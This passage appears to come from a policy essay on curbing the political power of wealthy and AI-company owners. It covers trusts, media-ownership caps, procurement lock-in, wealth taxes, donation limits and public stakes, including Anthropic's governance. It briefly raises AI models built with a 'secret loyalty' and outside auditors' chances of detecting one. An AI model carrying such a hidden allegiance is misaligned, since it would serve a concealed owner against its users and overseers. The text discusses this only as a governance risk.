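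According to *End of an empire?* (Zahradnicek-Haas, 2025), Babiš chose to place Agrofert in a new trust that has an independent administrator and will pass to his descendants when he dies. Before handing the company over, he paid himself a dividend of about €175 million (*Babis Cashed Out Agrofert Dividends amid EU Investigation*, Štandard, 2026).

A change in Czech law would not have helped much. Babiš knows that the trust holds Agrofert, he knows which subsidies Agrofert receives, and his family will inherit it. An AI founder's trust would have the same defect as long as it held the founder's company.

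In September 2026 the Commission asked the Czech authorities not to claim EU money for anything spent on companies linked to Babiš since the day he took office. It treated direct farm payments as low-risk and let them continue, according to Agris.cz's *EK kvůli Babišovi pozastavila část dotací Agrofertu* (2026). The distinction makes sense because a minister has little influence over a payment that every farmer receives under a formula, but much more over a grant that officials award case by case.

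All these laws apply to people in office. They would not have covered the Guptas, who held no post. A strict rule on relatives' interests might have covered Jacob Zuma, though, because his son owned shares in the Guptas' companies.

### Who may own what

American limits on media ownership date from a time when most people got their news from broadcast television. In 2004 Congress barred any company from owning stations that reach more than 39% of households, and a federal rule has long kept the four biggest networks from merging with one another. Neither limit covers cable channels or websites, so neither prevented the Ellisons from adding CNN and a stake in TikTok to CBS. Merger law covers whether a deal would reduce competition, but not whether it would give one family too much influence over the news.

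British ministers can consider whether a media takeover would give one owner too much influence over the news. In 2018 the competition authority concluded that full control of the broadcaster Sky would give Rupert Murdoch's family too much influence over British news. The government was willing to approve the takeover only if Murdoch's company sold Sky News, but another bidder then bought Sky. A similar test in the United States might have forced the Ellisons to sell CNN, but officials who answered to a president with strong views about CNN would probably have made the decision.

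The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires every EU country to assess whether a media merger threatens the variety of news or editors' independence. It also requires outlets to disclose who owns them. It does not cap ownership or break up existing groups. The Act would have exposed Berlusconi's purchases of rival networks in the 1980s to review, but Italian officials would have conducted it, and a European board could only have given an opinion.

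The effect of an ownership cap also depends on what it counts. Italy's 2004 media law let one owner have up to 20% of the country's television channels, according to Agence Europe's *Venice commission crticises Frattini and Gasparri laws* (2005). An owner with three of fifteen channels would be within that limit even if those three had 39% of the audience, as Mediaset's did in 2009. Italy also banned large television companies from buying newspapers, but the ban had an expiry date, and Berlusconi's government had to decide whether to extend it. The competition authority warned that it would examine whether either choice benefited him, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

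In 2024 the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed barring companies from owning several stages of the AI supply chain, such as cloud services and models. Congress imposed a similar rule in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because they could overcharge competing producers. SpaceX is an obvious candidate for separation today, since it launches military satellites, runs Starlink, owns X and develops AI models. But Musk might end up owning each of the separate companies, as John D. Rockefeller owned part of every company created by the breakup of Standard Oil, so a separation rule would have to bind owners as well as companies. It would also miss the most concentrated stages, such as chipmaking machines, which Akimitsu considers beyond the reach of antitrust because they are under foreign or state control.

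### Anthropic's trust and founder share

A company's charter can also limit its founders or protect them from everyone else, and Anthropic's does both. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes two shares that carry special votes but no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect a majority of the board, four of the seven directors according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The other belongs to a company of the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

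Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, who can't choose most of the directors. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock but have no general vote. Their supply contracts may give them other ways to apply pressure.

The founders could give away 98% of their stock and still keep the founder share's vote, Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of them cannot agree, the founder share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Multiple classes of stock have become common, with 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 having more than one, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

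The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Under the 2023 design, however, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority grows over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check how secure the trustees were.

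Trustees like these could appoint directors who refuse to let the company fund a super PAC or build a model with a secret loyalty, but the trustees cannot control what the founders do with their own money.

### Contracts a government can leave

Procurement rules deal with lock-in, the supplier's source of power over a government. A White House memorandum of April 2025, known as M-25-22, told federal agencies to write AI contracts that:

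- let them move their data and models to another supplier;
- oblige the supplier to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system;
- make prices and licensing terms clear;
- stop the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

The memorandum excluded national security systems, so it would have been little help in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

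The European Union's Data Act gives cloud customers, including public bodies, a legal right to leave their supplier. Since September 2025 the supplier can demand at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. From January 2027 it may not charge for switching. The EU has also published voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI.

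In the earlier example of a ministry that needed a year to replace its network, each month saved was worth $50 million, so faster switching would remove much of the supplier's leverage. But these rules mainly protect a customer who wants to leave. Ukraine's problem with Starlink was that the supplier could cut off service immediately. A government needs a contract clause that requires the supplier to continue service until a replacement is in place, and a court that can enforce it.

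A government also needs a replacement supplier that works. In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts so that it would not depend on one, paying Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion. Boeing's spacecraft had so many faults that NASA was still relying on SpaceX alone when Musk threatened to withdraw the company's Dragon capsule in 2025.

Publicly owned computers could provide another fallback. A government with its own data centre and a freely available model could keep a benefits office running if its AI supplier withdrew, though probably with a weaker system. Most public machines so far are for research, such as Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which runs on Nvidia chips.

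### Taxing fortunes and limiting donations

California campaigners proposed a one-time tax of 5% on residents worth at least $1 billion. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, arguing that billionaires would leave, and Rogelberg (2026), in *The great power gap*, reported that Larry Page and Sergey Brin already had. The tax might raise a lot of money, but it would barely reduce anyone's political spending power. It would take $12.2 billion of Page's $244 billion, leaving him enough to pay for the 2026 congressional campaigns 34 times over instead of 35. A tax would have to take 99.7% of his fortune to leave him with a tenth of what those campaigns cost.

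A narrower proposal, from the law professors Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow, is to tax the money that the very rich borrow against their assets as if it were income. Such borrowing lets them raise cash without selling shares. Fox and Liscow estimate that the tax would raise more than $100 billion. It would make political spending more expensive for founders who want to keep their stock, but they could still easily afford to spend.

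Limits on donations would do more, but the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment blocks most of them. Montana voters banned corporate campaign spending in 1912, when many still remembered William Clark and Marcus Daly. The Court struck down the ban a century later. In 2024 about three-quarters of voters in Maine approved a cap of $5,000 a year on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2025. Campaigners in Montana have since tried another approach, arguing that corporations have only the powers a state grants them, so a state could withhold the power to spend money on politics.

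Even if courts accept that argument, it would not apply to individuals. A ban on corporate spending would not have affected the $75 million that four people gave to Leading the Future. A national version of Maine's cap would have reduced their total to $20,000.

### Public stakes and the White House accord

If a government owned shares in AI companies, citizens would receive some of the profits and private owners would hold less of the wealth. The political effect depends on who votes the shares. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. It also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. Anthropic has put about 5% of its own stock, worth about $82 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares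 have no general vote, so they spread the wealth without giving politicians a say in the company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments that include internal safety teams and outside auditors. The commitments don't limit what the companies' owners may give to candidates, which news outlets they may buy or how dependent a ministry may become on the companies. Auditors could still help find secret loyalties in AI models, because access to a model's training gives them a better chance of detecting one, but they will look only if their contracts require it.

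### When the head of government is the greater danger

Almost every rule in this section gives someone in government more power over private owners, which a head of government can abuse. Merger review gave Trump's officials leverage over CBS. A procurement law let the Pentagon punish Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of its models. A July 2025 order by Trump made ideological neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies, which lets his officials judge what counts as neutral.

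In the 1990s a few businessmen owned much of Russia's industry and its main private television channels, and they helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996. Many Russians were glad when Vladimir Putin moved against these businessmen. In 2000 police arrested Vladimir Gusinsky, whose channel NTV had criticised Putin, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel the next year. In 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had funded opposition parties, and a state oil company later acquired most of his business. The authorities used tax and fraud charges, some of which may have had merit. Afterwards rich Russians could keep their fortunes only as long as Putin allowed it, and few of them funded opposition parties or critical news.
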